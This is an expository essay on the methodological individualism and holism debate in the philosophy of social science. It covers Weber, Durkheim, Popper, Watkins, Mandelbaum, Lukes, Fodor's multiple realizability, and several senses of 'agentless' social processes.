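# Methodological Individualism, Holism and Agentless Social Processes

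## What individualists and holists disagree about

Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists must explain social outcomes, in the end, by what individuals do, believe and want. Methodological holism is the view that some explanations in terms of social facts (institutions, class structures, an unemployment rate) are indispensable, or can stand without an account of the individuals involved. The dispute is about as old as the professional social sciences. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the name "methodological individualism" in 1908. Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, follows the sociologist Lars Udehn in counting three periods of intense argument: around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

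Suppose that crime rises in a city. One explanation is that unemployment rose. Another is that particular people lost their jobs, grew frustrated at having little money and no prospects, and turned to theft. Jackson and Pettit (1992) made this pair of explanations a standard case in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*. Both explanations have the same explanandum, or fact to be explained, which is the higher crime rate. They differ in their explanans, or what does the explaining. The first uses a social statistic, and the second uses a list of people with their circumstances and motives. The case is only an illustration. Nauta (2023) warns in *Curbing Crime with Employment* that research on unemployment and crime shows a much more complex relationship than the obvious one.

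Most participants classify an explanation only by its explanans, the facts that do the explaining. "Many people withdrew their money at once, so the bank ran out of reserves" is individualist by this rule, even though it explains something about a bank. The rule is hard to apply because the two camps disagree about which facts are social. Both count universities, revolutions and literacy rates as social. But many individualists count norms as individual facts, since a norm expresses what people believe they ought to do, and they count being a bus driver as a property of the driver. Holists reply that there are no bus drivers without a social organization to drive for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* points out that the two sides are therefore often attacking and defending different classes of explanations.

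### What exists and what explains

The debate between individualists and holists involves two separate questions. The ontological question is whether there are social facts over and above individuals. The explanatory question is whether facts about individuals always give the best explanation of social phenomena, or a necessary part of any good one.

Individualists and holists now disagree little about ontology. Most philosophers who write about it hold some version of supervenience, the view that social facts depend on individual facts and cannot change unless some individual facts change. A football club, for example, consists of people with certain beliefs and relations to one another, and it cannot become a golf club unless some of those people change their beliefs or relations. The dependence runs only one way, since the club remains a football club when a new goalkeeper replaces the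 old one. The same social fact can therefore rest on many different arrangements of people.

Individualists like supervenience because it rules out a group spirit that acts independently of individuals. Holists can accept it because it requires only that individual facts fix the social ones. As Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism* notes, it does not require anyone to be able to derive the social facts from the individual ones. In the crime case, both sides agree that the unemployment rate cannot change unless somebody's situation does, but this leaves open whether the rate or the list of people better explains why crime rose. A complete list would contain every name, age, debt and grievance in the city, and a reader could know all of it without knowing which details made a difference to crime.

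Some individualists use the ontological answer to settle the explanatory question. The sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere wrote in 2011 that social life exists only by virtue of the people who live it, and that any social fact must therefore have an explanation that refers directly to their actions. Holists accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Van Bouwel calls this inference the ontological fallacy. He allows that claims about what exists can bear on a particular theory or model, but objects to deriving a rule for all of social science from them. In Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism today* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Little similarly found that only the ontological claims of individualism still looked unequivocally plausible.

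Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, agrees that hardly anyone disputes the ontological claim in its loose form, but observes that nobody can evaluate supervenience without first agreeing on which properties are individual ones. Supervenience is easy to establish if being a bus driver counts as an individual property, but someone has to argue for it if only beliefs, desires and bodily movements count.

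### The two disputes about explanation

The older dispute is about whether social science could do without holist explanations. Methodological individualists hold that it could and should. Strong holists hold that it should offer only holist explanations, and moderate holists hold that it needs both kinds, in different cases. Strong holism never had much support and today has few defenders, if any, so the current dispute is between individualists and moderate holists, who disagree about whether social science needs holist explanations in addition to individualist ones. Many individualists still tolerate talk of firms and nations as shorthand, or as a stopgap until better data are available.

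The usual argument for individualism here is that explanations improve as they move from a whole to its parts. Holists answer that people have parts too. If an explanation about individuals is better than one about unemployment because individuals are smaller, then an explanation about their cells should be better than both, and one about chemistry should be better still. Neither side accepts this conclusion, so individualists need a reason for stopping at persons in particular, though the reply does not show that any holist explanation is good.

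The newer dispute, which took off around 1980, concerns microfoundations, which are accounts of how individual situations, choices and interactions link one social fact to another. Individualists in this debate make a weaker demand. They accept an economic depression as the main reason a war broke out, provided that the explanation includes an account of how the depression changed what people believed and did, and how their actions together led to war. Holists hold that the explanation is sometimes adequate without such an account.

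Individualists differ in how much they demand of an explanation, and some have changed their minds. The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg wanted every intelligible explanation to refer explicitly to what individuals do. Little wrote in 1994 that an explanation whose individual-level mechanisms are entirely unknown is no explanation at all. By 2012, Van Bouwel reports, Little asked only that some plausible account of the individuals be available, whether or not the explanation contains it. One of Little's reasons was that good sociologists make credible claims about large-scale causes without tracing them through individuals.

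The steep fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s illustrates what is at stake. Researchers proposed more police, new policing methods, harsher sentences, the decline of crack and an ageing population, among other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* uses the episode to show how much they could learn by comparing places. New York and San Francisco policed very differently and saw similar declines, which is evidence against policing strategy as the explanation. If crime turned out to have fallen because there were fewer young men, that would be a real discovery even if no one learned what the missing offenders would have been thinking. The explanation would still rest on an assumption about individuals, that a roughly stable share of young men have whatever thoughts lead to crime. But this is a very thin microfoundation, and hardly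 the account of choices and interactions that Hedström and Swedberg had in mind.

What a satisfactory answer needs also depends on the question. Van Bouwel has argued that the condition of the French state can fully explain why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750, since by 1789 the state had spent heavily on the American War of Independence and faced growing competition from England. Adding the beliefs of individual revolutionaries would not improve that answer. Individualists can reasonably reply that large-scale correlations are often misleading, and that a plausible route through individual choices is one of the better checks on whether a supposed cause had any effect. This is a good reason to look for microfoundations, but a weaker reason to require them in every explanation, since other evidence can sometimes provide the check, as the comparison of New York and San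 Francisco did.

Individualists and holists share a good deal, yet each side finds the other's position hard to believe. Ylikoski thinks this is because they focus on different things. Individualists focus on the views they oppose, which invoke laws of history that sweep people along or attribute goals and interests to whole classes and nations. Critics focus on how individualism is worded. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues that if individualists mean explanation by individuals alone, nobody has ever managed it. If they mean individuals plus the relations between them, they have included social structure, because such relations are what most modern theorists mean by structure. Individualists answer that Hodgson is too generous to modern theorists, many of whom never say how their structures and discourses connect to individual people. Both complaints seem fair. Holists of the sort individualists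 fear are about as hard to find as genuine sceptics about knowledge, as Ylikoski also notes.

### Weber and Durkheim

The German sociologist Max Weber gave individualism its classic statement in *Economy and Society* (1922), in a passage that a 1994 collection reprints as Weber's *Definition of Sociology*. For Weber, sociology studies action, which is behaviour to which a person attaches a meaning, such as apologizing for a cough, but not the cough itself. Only individual people act in this sense. A sociologist may talk about a state or a corporation but must treat it as the result of particular people's acts, because for sociology there is "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'". Weber granted that studying people's cells and biochemical reactions yields causal knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone understand why a person did something. This gives Weber a reason to stop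 at persons and so answers the argument about cells and chemistry, though it will persuade only those who want that kind of understanding from social science. Weber still considered collectivities important, because officials and ordinary citizens act on the belief that the state exists and that its laws are valid, and such beliefs, Weber thought, often have a decisive influence on what people do.

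*What is a Social Fact?*, the opening chapter of *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) by Weber's French contemporary Émile Durkheim, defines social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any one individual and constrain them all. For example, nothing forbids an industrialist to use the previous century's methods, but one who does will go bankrupt. Durkheim argued that rates of marriage, birth and suicide show social facts in a purer form, because individual circumstances cancel out when all cases are pooled. In a later chapter, excerpted as *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*, he held that the cause of a social fact must be sought among earlier social facts and not in the states of individual minds. He conceded that nothing collective can arise without individual minds, but thought that the way they combine, rather than the separate minds, explains social life.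 He compared this to a living cell, which contains only molecules but is alive because of the way they combine.

These two starting points conflict less than their reputations suggest. Durkheim's argument challenges attempts to derive society from the psychology of isolated people. Weber was not attempting this, since his individuals already have states and laws in mind when they act. An individualist who allows for relations between people can agree that a crowd behaves differently from how its members would behave alone. The argument from rates also proves less than Durkheim wanted, because pooling cases removes what is peculiar to each person but not a motive that thousands of people share, such as frustration at losing a job.

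### What "agentless" can mean

No one in this history denies that social processes involve people, but calling a process "agentless" can mean at least three different things, with very different drawbacks.

Calling a social process agentless can mean that it overrides its agents. On this view, a nation develops toward some goal, or a structure assigns people their functions, and the people involved have no influence over it. Critics usually ascribe this view to Comte, Hegel and Marx. The French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser defended a related view without the goal. He held that history is a process without a subject, in which the relations of production assign people their places and no individual or collective is the author. Very few people now believe in social powers that override individuals. If social facts depend on individual facts, it is hard to see how a structure could act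 independently of everyone who makes it up.

A much milder claim is that nobody intended the outcome. Individualists readily accept this, and Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper both made it central to their work. Hayek's example was a path through the woods. Someone takes the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth slightly. The next walker, also looking for the easiest route, is then a little more likely to go the same way and flatten it further. After enough walkers there is a path that no one planned, although every step in the process had an agent with an ordinary reason for taking it.

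"Agentless" can also mean that the outcome depends little on which agents carry out which steps. This report calls such processes agent-agnostic. Leon Goldstein, one of the critics of individualism in the 1950s, had something like this in mind when he wrote that, for laws of institutional change, who the people are "is not relevant to the problem". Jackson and Pettit make the same kind of claim about crime. They argue that if the people who turned to theft had kept their jobs but unemployment had been just as high, others would have had the motive and the opportunity instead.

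An unintended outcome need not be agent-agnostic. In Hayek's example of the woods, whether a path forms hardly depends on who walks there, but where it runs may depend a good deal on who went first. An agent-agnostic outcome can also be intended. If a board would replace any chief executive who refused a merger with one who would sign it, the merger is deliberate but does not depend on who holds the job.

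Someone can call a process agent-agnostic while accepting supervenience and supplying microfoundations, so the claim doesn't require strange social powers. Because it is about what would have happened with other people in place, even a detailed record of what the actual people did cannot establish it. One needs either comparable cases with different people or an account of what would have brought the substitutes in. In the crime case, that account might cite layoffs broad enough to put many people in the same position. The claim would seem much less plausible if the layoffs had instead hit one close-knit group with unusual ties to organized crime.

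Recent stories about AI risk use "agentless" in this agent-agnostic sense. They have done so most explicitly since 2021, when the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch coined "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process of this kind that also tends to resume its course when disturbed.

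## Popper, Watkins and the demand that explanations end in individuals

The individualism that philosophers debated in the 1950s began as an attack on theories of history. Between 1942 and 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper published long articles in the journal *Economica* against historicism, the view that social events are part of a larger process of development with its own laws. When Popper's articles became a book, *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he dedicated it to the victims of the "fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Bulle (2024), in *Methodological Individualism*, argues that earlier individualists also opposed historicism. In the 1880s Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics, quarrelled with Gustav Schmoller, the leader of the historical school in Germany. Schmoller described a national economy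 as a whole in which the spirit of a people governs everyone's economic habits.

Popper's main target was the supposed law of history. If such a law moves a society from one stage to the next, people's decisions cannot change its course. Hayek worried more about economists who write as if aggregates acted. The inflation rate, he thought, only describes the net effect of millions of decisions. Shoppers and manufacturers respond to the particular prices in front of them, and a planner who forgets this will overestimate how far anyone can steer the economy. Hayek also thought that correlations between aggregates leave events unintelligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* gives the example of a correlation between the price of wheat and the date of the first frost, which makes sense only once one knows that an early frost reduces the harvest, so that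 sellers compete less and buyers compete more.

Both men also had a political motive, since they thought that collectivist thinking prepared people for totalitarian rule. However, the method and the politics do not always go together. Dray (1967), in *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science*, points out that Thomas Hobbes explained society through individuals and favoured near-absolute government. Maurice Mandelbaum, a leading holist of the 1950s, rejected the idea of impersonal historical forces.

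### The logic of the situation

Popper proposed situational analysis, or the "logic of the situation", in place of historical laws. The investigator first reconstructs the problem a person faced, including their aims, information and obstacles, and then shows that their action was adequate to the situation as they saw it. Finally, the investigator works out what follows when many people in connected situations act at once. Popper described this as an attempt to extend the method of economic theory to the other social sciences.

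Popper thought that the main task of social science was to trace the unintended consequences of people's actions. A bank run is a simple case. A depositor hears that a bank may fail, and knows that it holds only part of its deposits in cash and pays whoever arrives first. Waiting could cost the depositor everything, while withdrawing the money takes a morning, so the depositor withdraws it. Thousands of others reason in the same way, and the bank fails although none of them wanted it to. Popper contrasted this approach with the "conspiracy theory of society", the belief that every social effect was arranged by somebody.

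Popper was an individualist, but he did not want to turn social science into psychology. He rejected John Stuart Mill's view, which he called psychologism, that the laws of society are ultimately laws of individual human nature. The bank run supports Popper's position because the rules about deposits explain most of it. The same anxious people would probably have stayed at home if the state had guaranteed their money. Popper also argued that our ancestors were social before they were human, since language presupposes society. If so, there were never any pre-social people whose psychology could explain how institutions began.

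The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a gap in this position. Weber stopped at individuals because only they have motives that an investigator can understand. But Popper denied that understanding plays any special role in social science, and held that all sciences look for causal explanations and test predictions. On that view, it is unclear why causes involving individuals should be better than any others. Popper did little to answer this question, and left the defence of the doctrine to a former student, J. W. N. Watkins.

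### Half-way and rock-bottom explanations

Watkins first stated the principle in *Ideal Types and Historical Explanation* (1952). He held that social scientists should explain social processes and events by deducing them from principles that govern the behaviour of the participating individuals, together with descriptions of their situations. As Dray observes, this rule is unusual because it specifies what an explanation must be about, whereas philosophers who set standards for explanation usually specify its logical form.

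Watkins gave the better-known version in *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1957), which Lukes (1968) quotes at length in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*. He wrote that individual people are the "ultimate constituents of the social world" and that every complex social situation results from a particular configuration of them, with their dispositions, beliefs, physical resources and surroundings. He allowed that an economist may explain one large-scale phenomenon by another, for instance inflation by full employment, but he called this an "unfinished or half-way" explanation. He held that a "rock-bottom" explanation requires deducing the inflation from statements about the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals".

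Watkins's example omits the rest of the deduction, but it might begin as follows. When few people are out of work, an employer who wants more staff has to offer higher wages to lure them from other firms. The other firms raise their own wages to keep them, and then raise prices to cover the cost. Workers whose pay now buys less ask for more. Nobody in this story responds to full employment as such or intends inflation.

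The model for this demand was physics. Newton explained the solar system by the masses, positions and motions of the bodies in it, and later physicists explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. Watkins used the comparison to clear up two misunderstandings. Molecules are not hot, and a social outcome likewise need not resemble the dispositions that produce it. Physicists do not track particular molecules, and Watkins similarly let the individuals in a rock-bottom explanation remain anonymous, with only typical dispositions.

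Watkins found that deduction is a demanding standard. In a note to the 1957 essay, he corrected his remarks about economic systems with negative feedback, in which a departure from some level sets off responses that counteract it. The economist A. W. Phillips had told him that such a system may settle down or swing more and more widely, depending on numerical values that economic measurements seldom supply. So an economist could know how every typical buyer and seller tends to respond and still be unable to deduce what the economy will do. Similarly, the story about wages and prices makes inflation intelligible, but nobody could deduce from it how much inflation there will be or whether it will last.

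Watkins did not think half-way explanations were false or empty, which weakens his case for always going further. The sociologist Lars Udehn objects that being able to explain a phenomenon through individuals does not mean one should, especially when the half-way explanation is enough for the purpose at hand. Bouvier (2011), in *Individualism, Collective Agency and the "Micro-Macro Relation"*, gives the example of a doctor who knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer. The doctor can advise patients to stop without knowing how smoke damages a lung, though learning how is still worthwhile. Bouvier thinks a fuller understanding of social phenomena also requires the individual level, because statistical correlations often remain puzzling.

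Watkins also argued that people are the only "moving agents in history", and that the alternative is to believe in superhuman ones. In 1955 he had illustrated the point with drunk driving, saying that alcohol causes road accidents only in a loose sense. Strictly speaking, it changes the people who drink it, and the behaviour of some of those people causes the accidents. Dray replies that "to cause individuals to cause is still to cause". If accidents rose after a cut in the tax on spirits, the tax cut would still be a cause, even though it worked entirely through drinkers. This reply does not require a superhuman agent. The holists Dray describes included people's psychology in their explanations and claimed only that it was not sufficient, a position missing from Watkins's two alternatives.

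### The exceptions

Watkins exempted two kinds of phenomena from the rule: those that social scientists can treat only statistically, and behaviour in which people respond to one another bodily, without deliberating. His examples of the second kind were mating couples, ecstatic singing at revival meetings and the rioting of panicking crowds. Individualists did not think these cases mattered much to social science, because "higher-grade" forms of organization connect people through ideas, often over long distances.

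Watkins concedes fairly little by making an exception for crowds. An observer can still explain a stampede in terms of individuals, by who saw what and who pushed whom, but can't cite their reasons, because for the moment they aren't acting on any. The exception does show how much Watkins relied on people acting on their beliefs. Its limits are also unclear. A queue outside a failing bank looks like a panic, but everyone in it may have thought carefully about joining.

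The statistical exception is much larger. It could cover the suicide rates that impressed Durkheim, many findings about crime and a large part of demography. According to Bouvier, Hayek dismissed the difference between statistical data and data about individuals as mainly a matter for demographers and sociologists rather than economists like himself. Bouvier also points out that a suicide rate only adds up separate deaths and does not describe a collective act. Watkins could therefore accept regular rates without accepting any collective force behind them. This protects his view of what exists, but his principle was about explanation. If a stable rate has only a statistical explanation, the principle does not apply to some of the most regular facts in social science, which are also facts for which it matters least who the individuals are.

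### Gellner and Goldstein

In 1956 the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner complained that individualism seems to rule out in advance that people's dispositions could be what a historical explanation explains, when "this is what they often or always are". For example, a town's religion and laws may explain why its merchants were thrifty. Watkins could answer that people acquire dispositions from other people, such as parents, priests and employers. He told Leon Goldstein, another critic, that individualism permits explanations by cultural conditioning as long as they refer to human factors and not to some inhuman law that forces people into a mould.

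That reply avoids a contradiction, but it doesn't explain where the priests and parents got their dispositions. Gellner argued in 1959 that Watkins faced the same infinite regress that Popper had found in psychologism. However far back the historian goes, people already live under institutions, so the regress gives no reason to treat either individuals or institutions as more basic. In practice an explanation has to take something as given, and it can reasonably start from an existing institution, as the account of the bank run started from the rules about deposits. Watkins could accept this, since he allowed descriptions of people's situations among his premises, but then it is less clear what makes the explanation rock-bottom.

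Gellner also predicted that individualism would turn social scientists into mass producers of biographies. Watkins rejected this, and his allowance for anonymous individuals is a good answer. An explanation of the bank run has to include depositors who prefer not to lose their savings, but it can leave out their names and life stories. It would work just as well for other depositors with the same preference. So a rock-bottom explanation can describe an agent-agnostic process. Watkins's individualism requires that people with suitable dispositions bring about the outcome, but the outcome need not depend on which people they are.

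Goldstein's first criticism, in 1956, did not apply to Popper and Watkins. He took individualism to require an exhaustive analysis of every social concept into psychological facts about individuals. The philosopher John Wisdom told him privately that Popper and Watkins did not use the term in this way, and Goldstein printed the remark but kept the criticism. He made a better objection in 1958, when he argued that the methodological rule was really a claim about what exists, presented as advice to researchers. Watkins did draw much of his confidence in individualism from ontology. He wrote that without the attitudes of shopkeepers, officials and housewives towards ration books, the books "shrivel into bits of cardboard". But he conceded that this does not entail individualism about explanation, because social laws might still govern what people's attitudes create, though he found this hard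 to believe. Goldstein was therefore right that Watkins relied heavily on ontology to support the rule, but Watkins did not confuse the two.

### Mandelbaum's bank teller

Mandelbaum's *Societal Facts* (1955) supplied the most durable example in the debate. In Lukes's retelling, a Martian watches a man behind iron bars take a piece of paper from someone and write on it. The Martian does not understand what is happening until someone explains that the man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip.

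Suppose one tries to explain this to the Martian using only words for what individuals think and do. Each definition replaces one social term with others. A teller is a person whom a bank employs to take in and pay out money, so the Martian needs to know what a bank is. A bank is an organization that accepts deposits and contracts to repay them in legal tender. Legal tender is the notes and coins that the law obliges creditors to accept, and a contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, so the Martian now needs to know about laws, courts and employment. One could try to avoid the word "bank" by describing what everyone in the building believes, but the teller believes that this is a bank and that customers have accounts there.

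The example shows that the obvious translations of talk about institutions into talk about individuals fail, which makes it very doubtful that any translation could keep all of the meaning. Lukes makes a similar point about armies. Statements about an army are true only because statements about soldiers are true, but the two do not mean the same thing, and nobody could be a soldier if there were no armies. This refutes the claim by Ian Jarvie, a defender of Popper, that "army" is just the plural of "soldier". Lukes's point is compatible with supervenience, and Mandelbaum accepted that social facts depend on what people do and think.

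The failure to translate social terms into individual ones does not refute Watkins's thesis, because the thesis was never about vocabulary. Miller (1978), in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation*, reads it as a constraint on explanation alone. He says that probably no one can define marriage without mentioning anything social, but that if a marriage custom exists because of what the participants believe about marriage, the thesis is satisfied. In the same way, the depositors' beliefs explain the bank run even though they are beliefs about a bank. Whether laws about institutions follow from laws about people is a separate question, which translating the terms would not settle.

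Mandelbaum also concluded that societal facts exercise external constraints on individuals. Even with a perfect withdrawal slip, the Martian would get nothing without an account. Watkins replied, in the notes to the 1957 essay, that individualists had never denied this. He held that, apart from its physical ingredients, the social environment that frustrates someone consists of other people, with their habits, loyalties and rivalries. He did deny that irreducible sociological laws ever carry anyone along. This seems right about the Martian, whose obstacle is a teller who will not pay. But the teller refuses because of the bank's rules, and a colleague at the next window would refuse too, so the rules explain more about why the Martian left without money than any fact about the teller does.

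### Lukes's dilemma

Lukes pressed individualists to say which facts count as facts about individuals. He sorted descriptions of people into four groups, from least to most social.

| Type of description | Lukes's examples | Explanations that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Genetic make-up, brain states | Eysenck's psychology of politics |
| Psychological, with no social reference | Aggression, gratification | Hobbes's appetites and aversions |
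| Social in a general way | Cooperation, power, esteem | Homans's elementary social behaviour |
| Tied to particular institutions | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Most working sociology and history |

If rock-bottom explanations may use only the first three types, individualism makes a bold claim, and Lukes sees no reason to believe it. The psychologist Hans Eysenck used questionnaires to sort political attitudes along two dimensions and then looked for their causes in the central nervous system. But nobody can identify a conservative attitude without knowing something about the society its holder wants to conserve, and Eysenck had no theory of how nervous systems produce societies. The sociologist George Homans started from forms of face-to-face behaviour that all people share. Even if he was right about them, Lukes says, the differences between institutions and societies remain to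 be explained, since what all societies have in common cannot by itself explain how they differ.

If individualists may also use the fourth type, Lukes thinks their thesis becomes harmless and pointless. Cashing a cheque presupposes a bank, so an individualist who talks about cheques has only "swept under the carpet" the social facts that the description presupposes. Lukes asks why anyone should have to talk about the bank teller but not the bank. He adds that Popper and Watkins admit "situations" and "inter-relations" into their explanations, and wonders why they still call the doctrine individualism. Hodgson later makes much the same complaint about structure.

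The first half of the dilemma is hard to answer, but the second is weaker than it looks, because a rule can allow any vocabulary and still forbid some explanations. An individualist who talks freely about banks and votes must still reject the claim that a law of history brought about the revolution, or that a class acted for reasons that none of its members had. Miller argues that Watkins's thesis, read in this way, is plausible and substantial, but false as a general rule because it excludes explanations by nonrational processes. He thinks such processes certainly control behaviour in small groups and may well do so in large-scale events, as some Marxist explanations suppose.

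Lukes narrowed his criticism in a new introduction to his book *Individualism* in 2006. He distinguished three variants of the doctrine and said his old definition fitted only one of them. He found the demand for microfoundations, which the political theorist Jon Elster and others had made since the 1970s, much easier to defend because it does not require explanations to refer only to individuals.

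### Was the tradition ever reductionist?

Some recent defenders of individualism think its critics misidentified the doctrine from the start. Bulle, a sociologist, rejects two standard readings of it. One treats it as the truism that only individuals act, and the other as a reductionist programme, which would need individuals whose properties are independent of the society they live in. She and Francesco Di Iorio put the case to Lukes in Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio, *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*. They argue that Menger and Weber opposed the idea that social laws control people like puppets, but did not object to social terms. Both used such terms freely and wrote about people whose beliefs make sense only within a particular culture.

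In reply, Lukes concedes a good deal, agreeing that neither Menger nor Weber was committed to what Bulle and Di Iorio call "linguistic exclusivism". But he maintains that Hayek, Popper and the economist Ludwig von Mises largely missed the influence of social structure on individuals. He has in mind Durkheim's interest in moral norms, which shape what people want as well as what they can get. Watkins's reply to Mandelbaum partly supports this criticism, since it treats the environment mostly as something that thwarts people's plans. But his reply to Goldstein accepts that culture can form people's dispositions.

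Watkins's writing only partly supports the defenders. In 1952 he remarked that no price can exist unless somebody has charged it, and no disciplinary code unless somebody refers to it. The attitudes that interested him were therefore attitudes to prices and codes, which no pre-social creature could have. Yet he then inferred that a social scientist should keep looking for explanations of a phenomenon until "he has reduced it to psychological terms". In the same paper, he compared the dispositions of a single personality, such as Brutus's disposition to put the state before his friends, to laws that hold for one man over a limited time.

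Defenders now tend to set Watkins apart from the rest of the tradition because he relied more on dispositions of this kind than on people's reasons. That may be fair to Weber and Hayek. But Watkins was the individualist critics read most, and Bouvier believes that the commentary on him biased much of the later debate, especially about whether large-scale explanations are reducible. Watkins wanted social scientists to deduce every large-scale phenomenon, apart from his exceptions, from premises about individuals and their situations. His critics were therefore right that he sought to reduce explanations, if not concepts. He did not try to translate social terms into terms about individuals, or to explain institutions by starting from people who had never lived under any.

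## Multiple realizability: one social kind, many arrangements of people

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives the standard account of how a deduction of the kind Watkins wanted could work. The best-known argument that such a deduction cannot work for social science is that many different arrangements of people can make up the same social kind.

### Reduction by bridge laws

Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of one science's laws by the theory of another. His main example was heat. In the Boyle-Charles law, pV = kT, p is the pressure of a fixed mass of gas, V is its volume, T is its absolute temperature and k is a constant. The kinetic theory treats the gas as many tiny elastic molecules that strike the walls of their container. From Newton's mechanics and a statistical assumption about the molecules' positions and velocities, physicists can deduce that pV = 2E/3,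 where E is the molecules' total kinetic energy.

This is nearly the Boyle-Charles law, but it does not mention temperature, and a deduction cannot normally introduce a term that its premises lack. The law follows once physicists add the premise that 2E/3 = kT. Nagel drew two conditions for reduction from this case. Some assumption must link each term that only the reduced science uses to terms of the reducing science (connectability), and the laws of the reduced science must then follow logically (derivability). Philosophers now call the linking assumptions bridge laws.

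A bridge law need not give the meaning of a term. Someone who says that the milk is at 10°C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. Nagel's model therefore suits Watkins much better than translation does. The visitor in Mandelbaum's bank example could not learn what "bank" means from words about individuals alone. But a bridge law for banks requires only that banks exist where, and only where, people are arranged in a certain way.

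Suppose a sociologist has a law about two social kinds, that S brings about T. An individualist finds that S exists exactly where people stand in arrangement R, and that T exists exactly where they stand in arrangement Q. If it is a law of psychology that R brings about Q, then the sociologist's law follows from that law and these two bridge laws.

### A law with "or" in it

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no such bridge law exists for pain. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes the main passage. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state must find a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam thought it far more likely that different animals have different physical states when in pain. If so, pain is multiply realizable, and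 each of those physical states is one of its realizers.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If people must accept worn and full-weight coins at the same value, they will spend the worn ones and keep the others. Fodor agreed that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". The bridge law would look like this:

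S if and only if R1 or R2 or R3 or …

Fodor gave two reasons for doubting that this is a law. One is that joining laws with "or" does not seem to produce another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But Fodor did not think it was a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, because sunlight and friction have nothing interesting in common, and neither do carbohydrates and heat.

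The other reason concerns the dots at the end. A law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, so the right-hand side must cover every system of money that anyone could devise. Even a complete list of the systems people had used, compiled at the end of history, would not explain why its items belonged together, and only enumeration could show that it was complete. An economist in 1900 with a full list, in physical terms, of the kinds of payment then in use could not have worked out that tapping a card on a reader would one day count as a payment without also knowing what money does.

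Fodor did not conclude that economics is independent of physics. He was willing to accept the long "or" statement as a true generalization, provided it was not called a law. Each realizer of S then leads to some realizer of T through its own physical process. On this view, reduction should explain how events come to conform to the laws of economics or psychology, and need not match the kinds of one science with those of another.

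This also explains why such laws have exceptions. If one realizer of S has no lawful connection to any realizer of T, then S will sometimes occur without T. Fodor's defence of higher-level laws thus allows that a realizer of a kind may lack the kind's usual effect.

### Churches, peer groups and revolutions

The argument reached social science in the 1980s. In *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, Kincaid (1986) argued that reductionist forms of individualism fail for much the same reasons as attempts to reduce mental terms to physical ones. He said that a revolution, bureaucracy or peer group could be made up of "any number of different relations between individuals", along with different beliefs and psychological states (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

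The sociologist Keith Sawyer made the same argument about churches in 2002 and borrowed Fodor's term "wild disjunction". One church might be a village parish whose members believe every line of the creed, another a national church that most people attend twice a year out of habit, and a third might have no clergy at all. A bridge law for "church" would have to list all of these, and any churches founded in the future. Sawyer called his position nonreductive individualism, because he accepted that only individuals exist but denied that social science reduces to facts about them.

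Fodor's own example gives this argument only limited support, because it shows variety in the physical forms of money, whereas an argument against individualism needs variety in the people. Wampum and cheques are very different physically, but people may accept both because they expect others to accept them in turn. Gresham's law could therefore fail to reduce to physics and still reduce to facts about individuals.

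Kincaid and Sawyer relied mainly on examples to argue that many different arrangements of people can realize the same social kind. How convincing these examples are depends on what counts as a fact about an individual. If an individualist may mention a person's belief that they belong to a church, then the village parish and the national church look more alike, since both consist largely of people with that belief. *Methodological Individualism and Explanation* (1990), a reply to Kincaid, takes roughly this view and argues that individualists can explain the phenomena by reinterpreting talk about social kinds. But if individualists may mention only attitudes with no social content, such as aggression or the desire for comfort, the list of realizers has no obvious end.

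Ylikoski thinks this disagreement is one reason arguments borrowed from the philosophy of mind have not settled the dispute. He also doubts that "levels", which seem natural for brains and minds, are a good way to think about the relation between people and societies.

Peer groups seem to differ only in detail. A peer group is a set of people of similar standing who spend time together and care what the others think, which is already close to a description of individuals. Revolutions are a better example for Kincaid. The people who made the French Revolution differed from those who made the Iranian one in class, belief and organization, and these differences remain even if we allow a rich vocabulary for describing individuals. But laws about revolutions are much harder to name than laws about money. Opponents of reduction need social kinds that can consist of very different arrangements of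 people and still follow laws, and their examples tend to meet one of these conditions better than the other.

### Particular events and kinds of event

Even if social kinds are as varied as Kincaid and Sawyer believed, individualists might still be able to explain every particular social event. Philosophers call a particular event a token and a kind of event a type, so the run on the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007 is a token of the type "bank run". Andrew Levine, Elliott Sober and Erik Olin Wright used this distinction against methodological individualism in the late 1980s. They accepted that facts about individuals might explain each token, but denied that these explanations together would explain the type. A complete account of who queued outside Northern Rock, and why, does not show what that run had in common with the American bank runs of the 1930s.

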